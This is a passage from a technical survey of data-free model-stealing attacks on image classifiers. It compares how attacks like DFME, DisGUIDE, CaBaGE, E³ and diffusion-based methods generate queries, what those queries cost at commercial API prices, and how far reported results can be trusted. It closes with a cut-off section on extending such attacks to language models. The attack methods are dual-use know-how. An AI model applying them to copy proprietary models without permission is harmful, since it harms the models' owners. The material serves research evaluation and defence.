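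Zhang and colleagues' attack reinitializes the generator with random weights at the start of each epoch, so the new generator doesn't inherit faults from the previous one's weights. The attacker picks random classes, and the generator trains for ten steps to make images that the surrogate assigns to those classes. Label smoothing and a class-balance term encourage variety in the images. The victim then labels the images, and the surrogate trains on them.

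Zhang and colleagues move the search for errors into the surrogate's loss by adding two terms. The first doubles the weight of any image that the surrogate and the victim classify differently. The second adds weight to an image if both models give the same label to an adversarial version of it, which they take as a sign that the models' decision boundaries are close to each other there. This check requires a second query per image, and the label it returns affects only the weight.

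With 60,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 61.9% accuracy, and 98.0% of the adversarial examples crafted on it fooled the victim. When Zhang and colleagues reran DFME, it reached 43.9% accuracy after about 4 million queries, although Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% with 20 million. The accuracy curves rose fairly smoothly on four datasets. Removing the extra weight on disagreements lowered the success rate of adversarial examples by about three points on each of three datasets, but this test didn't measure accuracy or stability.

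These are good results for so few queries, and they fit Truong and colleagues' view that errors are easy to find while the surrogate is poor. The drawback should appear later in training. With hard labels, if the surrogate gives 0.99 to the victim's predicted class, the gradient at that logit is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the query barely changes the surrogate. If it gives that class only 0.005, the gradient is −0.995. A generator rewarded for confidence treats the two images alike, and as the surrogate improves, more of the generator's images produce almost no gradient. Giving errors extra weight, as Zhang and colleagues' loss does, helps only when the generator produces images that the surrogate gets wrong.

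Shin and Choi's experiments also show that removing the adversarial objective doesn't guarantee stability. With one CIFAR-10 teacher, DAFL's accuracy late in training averaged 68.87%, with a deviation of 20.0 points between runs. They attribute this to a generator that had collapsed onto a few easy images.

The most direct evidence of what is lost when a generator doesn't look for disagreement comes from a test by Beetham and colleagues. They took a surrogate trained with DFMS, whose generator doesn't look for it, and trained it with Dual Students for another million queries, which raised its accuracy by more than five points. Some of the gain may come from the extra queries and from averaging two networks, but the result suggests that an attacker could begin without looking for disagreement, while errors are easy to find, and start looking for it once errors become rare.

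## Query cost and pretrained image generators

An attack with steadier training can still need many queries. MetaDFME used 10 million on CIFAR-10, and its clone was still ten points less accurate than the victim. Most attacks that need far fewer queries start with either a stock of images or a generator that someone else has already trained on images. MAZE and DFME have neither.

### The price of queries

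Rosenthal and colleagues warn that 20 million queries, the budget behind many CIFAR-10 results, could cost up to $100,000, or $5 per 1,000 images. They cite a 2016 paper for this, and current list prices are lower. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists the first 1,000 images each month as free, then $4.50 per 1,000 up to 5 million and $1.80 per 1,000 from 5 million to 20 million. Oracle charges $0.25 per 1,000 for image classification. If an attacker sent every query within one month, the bills would be roughly as follows.

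| Queries | Google | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $49,500 | $5,000 |
| 8 million | $27,900 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $446 | $25 |
| 5,000 | $18 | $1.25 |

Spreading the 20 million queries evenly over four months would raise Google's charge to about $90,000, because its lower rate applies only above 5 million images a month. So $100,000 is high but not absurd for Google, though it is twenty times the other provider's price. These prices are for general-purpose services, and a company could charge much more for a specialised model.

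### Where the queries go

Gradient estimates account for about 20.6 million of MAZE's 30 million queries and 5.7 million of DFME's 20 million. Dual Students and DisGUIDE don't need these estimates, but DisGUIDE still took 8 to 20 million queries to get its results on CIFAR-10.

The attacker also spends part of the query budget on the *cold start*, when the generator has random weights and produces noise until it improves. *DiMEx* says this wastes thousands of queries, and argues that the estimated gradients vanish because the victim's decision boundaries are undefined for noise. This explanation is doubtful, since an SVHN surrogate can learn a good deal from noise alone. On CIFAR-10, a more likely problem is that classifiers put most noise in the same two classes, as Micaelli and Storkey found.

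DFME's opening round uses about 0.01% of its budget of 20 million queries. The cold start matters mainly to an attacker limited to a few thousand queries, who runs out before the generator has learned anything. Larger attacks use most of their queries later. In Beetham and colleagues' experiments, DFME used more queries going from 75% to 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 than it had used to reach 75%. Many of these later queries are probably redundant, because the images either resemble earlier ones or are ones on which the surrogate already agrees with the victim.

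### A hundred real images

Kariyappa and colleagues tested how much a few real images help. In their variant MAZE-PD (for "partial data"), the attacker has 100 random images from the victim's training set, about 0.2% of the total. The attack adds a third network, the critic $D$, which comes from a type of GAN called the Wasserstein GAN. The critic learns to score real images higher than generated ones, under a penalty that limits how steeply its score can change. The gap between the two average scores then estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. The generator minimises

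$$\mathcal L_G=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)-\lambda D(x),\qquad x=G(z),$$

with $\lambda=10$. The first term rewards disagreement, as in MAZE, and the second rewards images that the critic takes for real ones. Resemblance to real images is thus part of the objective, not just a hoped-for by-product of the search for disagreement. The attacker owns the critic, so the gradient of its term is exact and costs no queries.

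MAZE-PD's surrogates reached 97% to 100% of their victims' accuracy on four datasets, compared with 90% to 99% for MAZE. MAZE-PD needed between a half and a twenty-fourth as many queries as MAZE to reach the same accuracy. The real images were much less useful without a generator. The older attack that perturbs 100 real examples stayed below 30% of the victim's accuracy on three of the four datasets. Because MAZE-PD keeps the disagreement term, these results show how much real images help adversarial training, but not how a generator trained on those images without the term would perform.

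### Unrelated photographs and drawn shapes

DFMS, the method of Sanyal and colleagues, doesn't need any of the victim's training images. Before the attack, it trains an ordinary GAN on images unrelated to the victim's task. These can be photographs of other objects, or 50,000 grey computer-generated drawings of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles of random size on a plain background. Some drawings contain up to 100 small shapes, which give them texture.

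The attacker then trains a rough surrogate with 50,000 queries, uses it to spread the generator's images over the classes, and trains a fresh surrogate with another 50,000. After that, the attacker alternates between training the generator and the surrogate until the query budget runs out. A discriminator keeps the generated images close to the photographs or drawings throughout.

Sanyal and colleagues compared three sources of images for a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.59% accuracy. The photographs came from CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10.

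| Images used for the GAN | Hard labels, 8 million queries | Soft labels, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| Photographs, 40 classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |

Ten classes of photographs were no better than drawn shapes overall, but 40 classes added 6.5 points with hard labels, so realism alone doesn't explain the benefit. The larger set is more varied but also has four times as many images, and the comparison can't separate the effects of variety and size.

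DisGUIDE reached 87.93% with hard labels and the same 8 million queries, without any image prior. Pretraining on drawn shapes therefore gave DFMS no advantage over a better-designed adversarial game, though pretraining on forty classes of photographs did. DFMS also shows that the cold start isn't the main reason these attacks need so many queries. Its generator can already draw before the attack begins, and the two preparatory stages take only 100,000 queries, yet the attack went on to use 8 million.

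### Photographs in place of a generator

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, drop the generator altogether. Their attack, E³, sends the victim real photographs from ImageNet and trains the surrogate on the soft labels. The adversarial game gives way to a single choice of images before the attack starts. A language model turns each class name into a list of numbers, and the attacker scores ImageNet class $i$ by its similarity to the victim's classes:

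$$\text{sim}_i=\sum_j\cos\big(E(o_i),E(t_j)\big).$$

Here $o_i$ is the name of the ImageNet class, $t_j$ is the name of one of the victim's classes, and $E$ is the language model's encoding. Classes with higher scores supply more of the queries.

With 100,000 queries, E³ reached 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the victim's own accuracy was 94.97%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as 0.5% of the query budget of DFME, which scored 40.61% with 20 million queries in their rerun. The gap of more than 50 points is misleading because Truong and colleagues originally reported 88.1% for DFME, though E³ is still well ahead of that figure.

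Selecting the photographs added little accuracy. A surrogate trained on random ImageNet photographs was only 0.37 points less accurate than one trained on the selected photographs. Photographs from CIFAR-100 did 1.22 points worse than the selected ones, although CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share a source. Even the victim's own training images, with 50,000 queries, were only about one point better than ImageNet (95.48%). The choice of images mattered more for a victim trained on CIFAR-100, where E³ reached 78.37% with the victim's own training images and 72.31% with ImageNet photographs.

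E³'s training procedure probably matters a good deal. It divides the victim's log-probabilities by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax again, which gives the same result as dividing the hidden logits by $\tau$. This works for the same reason as DFME's logit recovery, because the unknown constant cancels. In the data-free tests $\tau$ is 1,000, so high that the softmax is almost linear. For logits $v_k$ and $s_k$ that average zero over $K$ classes, the gradient of the KL divergence becomes approximately

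$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial s_k}\approx\frac{s_k-v_k}{K\tau^2},$$

which is the gradient of a squared error between logits, apart from a constant. The surrogate thus learns from every logit, including those of unlikely classes. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, high temperatures sped up training and raised the final accuracy, which changed little once $\tau$ exceeded 10.

### Images from a diffusion model

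An attacker without a suitable photo collection can use a public image generator to make one. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text description. Shi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make 200,000 images for each dataset, with prompts made up of "a photo of a" and a class name, then shrank them to the victim's image size. The generation process does not respond to the surrogate or the victim, so it involves no adversarial game.

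The attack first trains the surrogate on all the images, using the class names in the prompts as labels. The victim then labels a subset with equal numbers of images from each class, and the surrogate continues training on those labels.

The surrogate reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the first stage alone, which used no queries. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% after 5,000 hard labels and 87.9% after 200,000, compared with about 94% for the victim. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 45.5% without queries and 60.5% after 150,000.

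A classifier that reaches 80.6% accuracy without queries has learned nothing from the victim, so this result isn't extraction. It shows that someone who can describe the classes can often train a fair classifier independently. The victim's contribution is the improvement over 80.6%, which was only about one point with 5,000 hard labels. With 5,000 soft labels, accuracy rose to 88.8%, slightly above the 88.1% that DFME reached with 20 million queries. Soft labels also seem to have produced a closer copy. With 150,000 queries, adversarial examples made on the surrogate by a standard iterative method fooled the CIFAR-10 victim 98.7% of the time with soft labels and 70.8% with hard ones.

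The comparisons with DFME and DisGUIDE at 5,000 queries are less informative, because so few queries barely train their generators. A fairer comparison allowed the older attacks 500,000 queries, and the diffusion-based surrogate still beat the best of them by 32.3 points on CIFAR-10. However, 500,000 is still far below the 8 million or more queries that DisGUIDE normally uses.

### Searching inside a frozen generator

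*DiMEx* (2026) also uses Stable Diffusion but tries to choose its images according to the victim's answers. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a compact code of 16,384 numbers, its *latent*. The attack leaves the generator's weights frozen and searches for useful latents by Bayesian optimisation:

1. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts which points in a small search space will make the victim most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its output.
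2. A fixed random matrix turns the most promising point into a full latent.
3. The attacker makes several slightly altered copies of the latent, and Stable Diffusion turns them into images.
4. The victim labels the images, which join the surrogate's training set, and its entropy at the chosen point updates the Gaussian process.

The surrogate trains on the collected images at the end and doesn't influence the search, so the search targets the victim's uncertainty instead of disagreement between the victim and the surrogate.

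Using the entropy of the victim's output to guide the search makes sense for soft labels but not for hard ones. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero and can't guide the search. Yet the attack's best-known result uses hard labels, reaching 52.1% agreement with an SVHN victim after 2,000 queries, compared with 35.6% for DFME. Without an explanation of how the search works with hard labels, this advantage is easier to attribute to Stable Diffusion's images than to the optimisation.

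The next table gives agreement with the victim at the smallest and largest budgets, all with hard labels. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | DFME, 2,000 queries | *DiMEx*, 2,000 | DFME, 100,000 | *DiMEx*, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 35.6% | 52.1% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.1% | 41.5% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| GTSRB | 38.2% | 55.4% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| STL-10 | 12.4% | 45.2% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
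| CIFAR-100 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

On this evidence, the pretrained generator does better on all five datasets at first, but DFME, the adversarial one, overtakes it on three of them by 100,000 queries. The DFME figures are hard to believe. Beetham and colleagues got 68.40% accuracy from DFME on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and 20 million queries, so 85.2% agreement with 100,000 queries would be a remarkable improvement. At DFME's usual settings, 2,000 queries would be enough for only one full round. Neither the early lead nor the later reversal should be relied on much until someone repeats the comparison.

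### Whether these attacks are still data-free

Researchers use the term "data-free" in different ways. Kariyappa and colleagues don't apply it to MAZE-PD. Sanyal and colleagues apply it to the drawn shapes but list photographs separately. Rosenthal and colleagues reserve "completely data-free" for methods like theirs that need no such images. Zhu and colleagues count ImageNet photographs as data-free because the photographs don't come from the victim's task. *DiMEx* calls an attack data-free if the attacker has no training data and no similar substitute, even if the generator learned from a huge collection of photographs.

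If "data-free" rules out all real images similar to the victim's training data, attacks that query with drawn shapes are data-free, but attacks that use large pretrained generators aren't. Stable Diffusion can draw a frog because it was trained on pictures of frogs, so an attacker who uses it still depends on real data that someone else collected.

This matters most for victims that classify unusual images. *DiMEx* notes that medical and industrial imaging often lack a public dataset similar enough to serve as queries, but its tests cover only digits, traffic signs, and everyday objects and animals. The victims in Shi and colleagues' experiments also classify familiar things, such as fruit and birds. A general image generator might produce poor hospital scans, and these experiments can't show how much that would hurt the surrogate.

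Class names are prior knowledge too. Shi and colleagues' prompts depend on them, so the attack would be harder to start if the victim model returned only numeric codes for its classes. This would barely affect E³, since random ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as selected ones.

### Economical generators trained from scratch

Some attacks still train the generator from random weights but try to get more from each query. IDEAL (2022) does not estimate the victim's gradient. According to Zhu and colleagues, it instead trains the generator on the entropy of the surrogate's predictions. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes IDEAL and a 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues as cooperative games, because the generator makes images that the surrogate can classify confidently.

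Pei and colleagues object that such images teach the surrogate little. Their own method, QEDG, keeps the cooperative game but adds two terms to the generator's loss:

$$\mathcal L_G=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{div}}.$$

The classification term favours images that the surrogate assigns to chosen classes. $\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}$ is the variance of the surrogate's class probabilities, which is lowest when they are all equal, so minimising it moves images towards the surrogate's decision boundaries. Minimising this term alone would gather the images where all the classes meet. $\mathcal L_{\text{div}}$ counters this by pushing images of the same class apart.

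QEDG also gets several training images from one query. If the surrogate and victim agree on an image, the attacker flips or rotates it and reuses the victim's label. Pei and colleagues checked that the victim's label seldom changes for such copies, presumably because these images lie well away from its decision boundaries.

With 30,000 hard labels, QEDG reached 43.86% on CIFAR-10 and 66.58% on SVHN. In the same tests, IDEAL scored 33.88% and 60.71% with 50,000. An ablation on CIFAR-10 suggests that diversity does most of the work:

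| Additions to the basic attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Variance term only | 23.1% |
| Reused labels only | 31.9% |
| Diversity term only | 40.8% |
| Diversity and variance terms | 38.8% |
| Diversity term and reused labels | 41.9% |
| All three | 43.8% |

Pei and colleagues found that adding the variance term to the diversity term alone lowered accuracy, but adding it when the attack also reused labels raised accuracy by about two points. Moving queries towards the surrogate's boundaries may therefore help less than keeping them varied.

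Two other attacks have similar aims. *Model-Guardian* (2025), a defence paper, lists the "query-limited" QUDA (2023) and the "query-efficient" DualCOS (2024) among earlier work on data-free stealing. DualCOS uses two surrogates, and Shi and colleagues say it still needs millions of queries. They didn't compare their own attack with DualCOS because the DualCOS code wasn't available.

These reductions in queries are all small compared with those from using pretrained image generators. Shi and colleagues' surrogate was nearly twice as accurate as QEDG's on CIFAR-10 and needed a sixth of the queries. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, IDEAL reached 19.13% accuracy with 300,000 queries, while E³ reached 72.31% with 100,000.

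### The case for adversarial training with a good image prior

CaBaGE is the strongest representative of adversarial training for a comparison, since it has the highest accuracies of the attacks that train a generator from scratch. In the table below, every victim is a 34-layer ResNet, and each percentage is the surrogate's accuracy divided by its victim's. When an entry has two budgets, the first is for CIFAR-10.

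| Attack | Labels | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBaGE, adversarial generators | Soft | 20 million; 10 million | 99% | 98% |
| E³, ImageNet photographs | Soft | 100,000 | 98% | 88% |
| Shi and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Soft | 5,000; 150,000 | 95% | 90% |
| CaBaGE, adversarial generators | Hard | 8 million; 10 million | 93% | 83% |
| Shi and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Hard | 200,000; 150,000 | 94% | 76% |

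An attacker has little reason to train a generator adversarially for CIFAR-10. Extraction with photographs came within a point of CaBaGE using 1/200 of the queries, and extraction with diffusion images matched CaBaGE on hard labels using 1/40. The attacker also avoids mode collapse and instability because no generator needs training. E³ took about a fifth as long as DFME.

The results on CIFAR-100 are less clear. CaBaGE's surrogates were 7 to 10 percentage points closer to their victims with both kinds of label, but they took 67 to 100 times as many queries. With more queries, the attacks that use images from pretrained generators might catch up, or they might level off because nothing steers their images towards the surrogate's remaining errors. Running Dual Students on a DFMS surrogate improved it, which suggests that looking for disagreement could help at that point, although that surrogate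 hadn't started from a large pretrained generator.

Differences in how the surrogates learn make it harder to judge the effect of the queries. In *DiMEx*, a baseline that queries with ImageNet photographs reached 83.5% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 soft labels. Zhu and colleagues made the same number of queries with randomly selected ImageNet photographs and got about 94% accuracy. The gap between these two attacks, which used nearly the same queries, is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to better queries.

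MAZE-PD is the only one of these attacks that combines real images with a search for disagreement, and it needed far fewer queries than MAZE. An obvious next step is to search a frozen diffusion model for images on which two surrogates disagree, and compare them with ordinary images from the same model, using the same training procedure and budget. Neither Shi and colleagues nor *DiMEx* reports such a test. For now, the evidence favours images from pretrained generators for familiar subjects and small budgets. Adversarial training may still help to correct the last errors or to copy models whose subject no public generator can produce.

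## How far the reported results can be trusted

Published accuracies for the same attack can differ by far more than a new attack improves on an old one. When other groups reran MAZE, DFME and DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, all three attacks scored lower than in the original papers.

| Attack and labels | Original result | Later rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MAZE, soft | 89.85% with 30 million queries, victim 92.26% | 45.6% with 20 million, victim 95.5% |
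| DFME, soft | 89.9% with 30 million, victim 95.5% | 59.09% with 30 million, victim 95.55% |
| DisGUIDE, hard | 87.93 ± 1.74% with 8 million, victim 95.54% | 81.82% with 10 million, victim 95.55% |

Truong and colleagues reran MAZE, and Nguyen and colleagues reran the other two. Each group was presenting its own attack, so it had more reason to tune that attack than the older ones.

### What changed between the originals and the reruns

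The two MAZE figures come from quite different experiments. Kariyappa and colleagues attacked a 20-layer ResNet with a 22-layer Wide ResNet, which has more channels in each layer. Truong and colleagues attacked a 34-layer ResNet with an 18-layer one and used 10 million fewer queries. They also had to rebuild MAZE from the paper because Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share the code at the time, though they released it later. The 45.6% is therefore weak evidence against the original figure, but it suggests that MAZE depends heavily on the victim model or on details missing from the paper.

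The DFME rerun is harder to dismiss because it used the same network designs and budget as the original, yet scored 31 points lower. Other groups' reruns with 20 million queries also vary widely. Truong and colleagues reported 88.1%, Miura and colleagues got 80.6% after adapting the published code, and Zhu and colleagues got 40.61%. Miura and colleagues had a rule for restarting failed runs. If some DFME runs do fail, a single result can be far from the average. Neither the original paper nor the 2025 rerun reports the spread between runs.

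The learning rate is another possible cause. Nguyen and colleagues list a generator learning rate of 0.1 for the extraction attacks in general, whereas DFME originally used 0.0005 and DisGUIDE 0.0001. A rate hundreds of times higher than the original could severely weaken either attack. But the 0.1 may apply only to the outer steps of MetaDFME.

Chance is unlikely to explain DisGUIDE's lower score in the rerun. Rosenthal and colleagues averaged five runs, and their reported interval implies a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 to 2.0 points, depending on how they calculated the interval. The rerun scored at least three standard deviations below their average, even though it used 2 million more queries.

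DisGUIDE's released code also seems to work. When Rosenthal and colleagues reran it for their CaBaGE paper, they got results in line with the originals. The surrogate agreed with the victim on 89.38% of test images (its fidelity), and the victim was wrong on 4.46%. Even if the surrogate had copied all of those errors, its accuracy would have been $89.38-4.46=84.9\%$, which is still above 81.82%. This suggests that the 81.82% figure comes from a change in the setup, although the rerun isn't an independent replication because the two papers share authors.

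Two small differences might account for part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention DisGUIDE's grey images, which may have added about 2.4 points to the original figure. They might also have tested a single surrogate instead of the combined pair, which would lower their figure by about 0.6 points, since individual surrogates averaged 87.33%. Nguyen and colleagues point instead to a change in the range of the pixel values.

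### Pixel scaling

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programmers usually rescale these numbers before training. Dividing by 255 gives values from 0 to 1. Doubling those and subtracting 1 gives values from −1 to 1. Programmers also commonly subtract the training set's average and divide by its standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 gives a range of roughly −2 to 2.

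The generators in DFME and DisGUIDE produce values between −1 and 1. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the DisGUIDE group scaled its victim models' training data to the same range without saying so in the paper. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker would rarely know a black-box model's input range, so they left the data unscaled in all their attacks.

To see why this might matter, suppose the generator, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, produces −0.5 for one pixel. If the victim was trained on values from −1 to 1, this pixel is dark, a quarter of the way up from the minimum. If the victim was trained on values from 0 to 1, −0.5 is below the minimum, and no photograph contains it. The same is true of every negative output, which is half of the generator's range. If the victim was trained on values from −2 to 2, every output is possible, but the generator can't reach the darkest or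 brightest quarter of the victim's range.

A mismatch in pixel range could waste queries on images with values no photograph can have, where the victim's outputs may have little to do with its behavior on photographs. It could also harm the surrogate directly, because the statistics stored in its batch-normalization layers may be wrong for photographs in a different range. The generator could learn to produce only positive values, but the disagreement loss does not particularly encourage this.

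The existing evidence suggests that knowing the victim's preprocessing has a small effect with soft labels. In an appendix to the DisGUIDE paper, Rosenthal and colleagues compare an attacker who knows it with one who doesn't. With 8 million queries, the surrogates scored 93.45 ± 0.23% and 93.36 ± 0.16%. The paper's other DisGUIDE results assume that the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing.

This appears to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' account, but both could be right. An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing can still benefit if the victim's range happens to suit the generator. The match may have been unintentional, because DisGUIDE's 34-layer victims were existing models from Fang and colleagues' distillation project.

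The scaling mismatch could explain some of the six points that DisGUIDE lost, since the appendix didn't test hard labels. It could also have lowered DFME's accuracy, but it is a poor explanation for a loss of 31 points. DisGUIDE lost far less on the same unscaled data, and MetaDFME still reached 85.24%, so the mismatch doesn't severely reduce every attack's accuracy. It could account for most of DFME's loss only if DFME were much more sensitive to it than the other two. It doesn't explain the MAZE rerun, which predates this change.

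A direct test would be to train the same victim design once on each range and run the same attack several times against both. Neither group reports such a test with hard labels, so the size of the scaling effect is unknown.

An attacker would face this problem only if the service takes raw numbers without documenting their range. If the service accepts image files, the attacker can convert the generator's outputs to the range from 0 to 255, and the service does its own rescaling.

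Rounding queries to fit an image file would also disrupt DFME's gradient estimates. A nudge of 0.001, spread over 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.00002. Neighbouring levels in an image file are about 0.008 apart on the generator's scale, so rounding would erase nearly all of these changes. DFME's published accuracies therefore depend on the victim accepting much finer values than an ordinary image file can hold.

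### Tuning and uncounted queries

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets leave out the queries used for tuning. Tuning could easily take more queries than the attack itself. For example, comparing five settings on CIFAR-10 at 20 million queries each would take 100 million.

The attacker also needs a way to tell which setting is best. Rosenthal and colleagues chose DisGUIDE's replay settings by measuring the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, which a data-free attacker doesn't have. For CaBaGE, they kept most settings fixed but varied the surrogate's learning rate with its architecture and the query budget. For LeNet, a small early network, they used a rate of 0.1 with 25,000 queries and 0.01 with 100,000. They concede that there is no easy way to tune such an attack and that real attacks will need one.

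An attack's success can depend on a single setting. Rosenthal and colleagues ran DisGUIDE against AlexNet victim models, first with its usual three replay batches per round and later with 12.

| Victim's dataset | Queries | Accuracy with 3 replay batches | Accuracy with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25,000 | 18.11% | 74.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100,000 | 54.47% | 74.66% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 19.39% | 64.01% |
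| CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | 24.73% | 26.25% |

Extra replay barely helped in the earlier CIFAR-10 test with soft labels, so an attacker who tuned the attack there would have had little reason to raise replay to 12. If they then used the default on MNIST, they would have got a nearly useless copy without knowing it.

Even the query count in the main experiment can be wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the published code for IDEAL sends the victim altered copies of an image but counts them all as one query. For most datasets, the code sends each image and its mirror image, which doubles the true number of queries. For the CIFAR datasets, it also shifts images by up to four pixels in each direction, which allows nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and two mirrorings, or 162 versions of each image. A stated budget of 250,000 queries could then mean as many as 40.5 million.

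Rosenthal and colleagues reran IDEAL without the alterations, and it reached only 20.40% against a 34-layer CIFAR-10 victim. This correction may be too harsh because it also removes the varied training images, which the attacker could have kept without extra queries by reusing the victim's label for the original image. They also ran the corrected version with only one random seed. Still, any comparison that used IDEAL's code unchanged may have considerably understated how many queries IDEAL needs.

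### Runs and metrics

Runs with identical settings can produce very different results. Rosenthal and colleagues ran a version of CaBaGE nine times on a victim trained on a small part of ImageNet, and its accuracy was 39.57 ± 8.13%. This implies a standard deviation of more than ten points between runs, so a single run in such a setting is weak evidence of which of two attacks is better.

The narrow intervals in Nguyen and colleagues' stability results come from repeated tests during an attack. They show how much accuracy moved within a quarter of the budget, but not whether another run would end at the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues don't state how many runs they made.

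The CaBaGE paper contains one of the more careful comparisons, and its evidence that CaBaGE outperforms DisGUIDE is good but not uniform. Rosenthal and colleagues gave DisGUIDE the same number of replay batches as CaBaGE, ran both nine times in each of 13 settings, and tested the differences for statistical significance. CaBaGE was significantly better in ten settings and DisGUIDE in one. With 13 tests, a few differences might look significant by chance. Under the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, CaBaGE's advantage is still significant in six settings and DisGUIDE's in one.

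Most results are accuracies, and how much they reveal about fidelity depends on the task. If the victim has accuracy $v$ and the surrogate has accuracy $a$ on the same images, then

$$a+v-1\;\le\;\text{fidelity}\;\le\;1-|v-a|.$$

The lower limit holds because both models must be right on at least a fraction $a+v-1$ of the images. The upper limit holds because the models must differ on at least a fraction $|v-a|$ of the images to have different accuracies. For CaBaGE on CIFAR-10 with soft labels, these limits put fidelity between 89.9% and 98.8%, so accuracy is a fair guide to fidelity. But on CIFAR-100, fidelity could be anywhere from 53.5% to 98.4%.

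The measured fidelity on CIFAR-100 was 89.56%, so a surrogate with 98% of the victim's accuracy still predicted a different label from the victim on about one test image in ten.

### A review of 47 attacks

These problems extend well beyond adversarial generators. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. They sorted the attacks into 24 categories by the attacker's data, the detail in the victim's answers, and whether the surrogate shares the victim's design. They argue that only attacks in the same category can be compared fairly. No category contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter contain none.

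Sorting the papers required guesswork. Few papers defined what the attacker was supposed to know, so Oliynyk and colleagues mostly inferred this from the experiments. Some papers defined one kind of attacker and then tested another.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers and CIFAR-100 in only eight. The most common victim is a 34-layer ResNet and the most common surrogate is an 18-layer ResNet, which is also the most common pairing. Because both are ResNets, success with this pair is limited evidence about victims with other architectures. Oliynyk and colleagues found no attacks on vision transformers, a newer design that was among the leaders on CIFAR-10.

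CaBaGE's results show that CIFAR-10 results may be a poor guide to harder tasks. With 2 million hard-label queries, its surrogate reached 43.75% on CIFAR-100, where the victim scored 77.52%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images with four times as many pixels, the same budget gave 15.36%, compared with the victim's 59.28%. The comparison can't separate the effect of larger images from that of more classes, and a larger budget might narrow the gap. Most attacks have no published results on images this large.

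Oliynyk and colleagues also found that the papers share no measure of success. Many leave out fidelity. Some report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. Larger changes to an image generally fool a model more easily, and the largest change allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across 12 papers that measured transferability, so their scores aren't comparable.

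Query counts have a similar problem because they don't reflect the difficulty of the task. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest comparing the count with the size of the victim model or of its training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so DFME's 20 million queries amount to 400 per training image, while many attacks that use real photographs need no more than one per training image.

They recommend that researchers testing a new attack specify, before any experiments, the attacker's data, what the attacker knows about the victim's design, any pretrained models, the form of the victim's outputs and the query budget. If the attacker checks progress on images labelled by the victim, those queries should also count toward the budget. Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the surrogate started from pretrained weights.

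Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing attacks that make the same assumptions, reporting both accuracy and fidelity on an unmodified test set, and testing the contribution of each new component. They also ask researchers to publish code and negative results, and to test attacks against defences and, where ethical, against real services.

Following this advice would have made the MAZE and DFME disputes easier to resolve. But the recommendations don't cover repeated runs or swings in accuracy during an attack, both essential for judging stability.

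### What a convincing stability claim would report

- Accuracy at regular points in several independent runs, with the swings within each run kept separate from the differences between runs.
- The accuracy of every run's final checkpoint and its distance from that run's peak. The DisGUIDE paper gives averages for both. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, they were 87.93% at the end and 88.94% at the peak.
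- The number of runs that failed or that the researchers restarted.
- All queries to the victim, including altered copies and tuning, and a method for choosing settings without labelled test images.
- A successful reproduction of each older attack's original result with its developers' code, followed by changes to the setup one at a time, including the pixel range.
- The same learning-rate schedule for every attack, or a test of how much the schedule matters, because cutting the rate steadies accuracy by itself.
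- Fidelity as well as accuracy, with at least one victim from a different design family and one that takes larger images.

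## Language models and other victims beyond image classifiers

The attacks described so far depend on being able to change pixels by tiny amounts and on the image classifier returning a short list of numbers or a single label. A language model reads and writes text, so an attacker has to set up the game differently to copy one.

### What changes with text

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every token a probability of coming next, draws one, and repeats. If the query generator were a language model, a small change to its weights would shift these probabilities but leave the sentence the same unless the model drew a different token. The factor $\partial x/\partial\theta_G$ in the chain rule would then be zero or undefined, so backpropagation couldn't train the generator even if the victim supplied exact gradients.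 Forward differences would fail too, because they require changing the input by a small amount, such as 0.001, and a word can only be replaced by another word.

The usual way round this treats the quantity to be raised as a reward. If a model with weights $\theta$ writes text $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y)$, and $y$ earns reward $R(y)$, then

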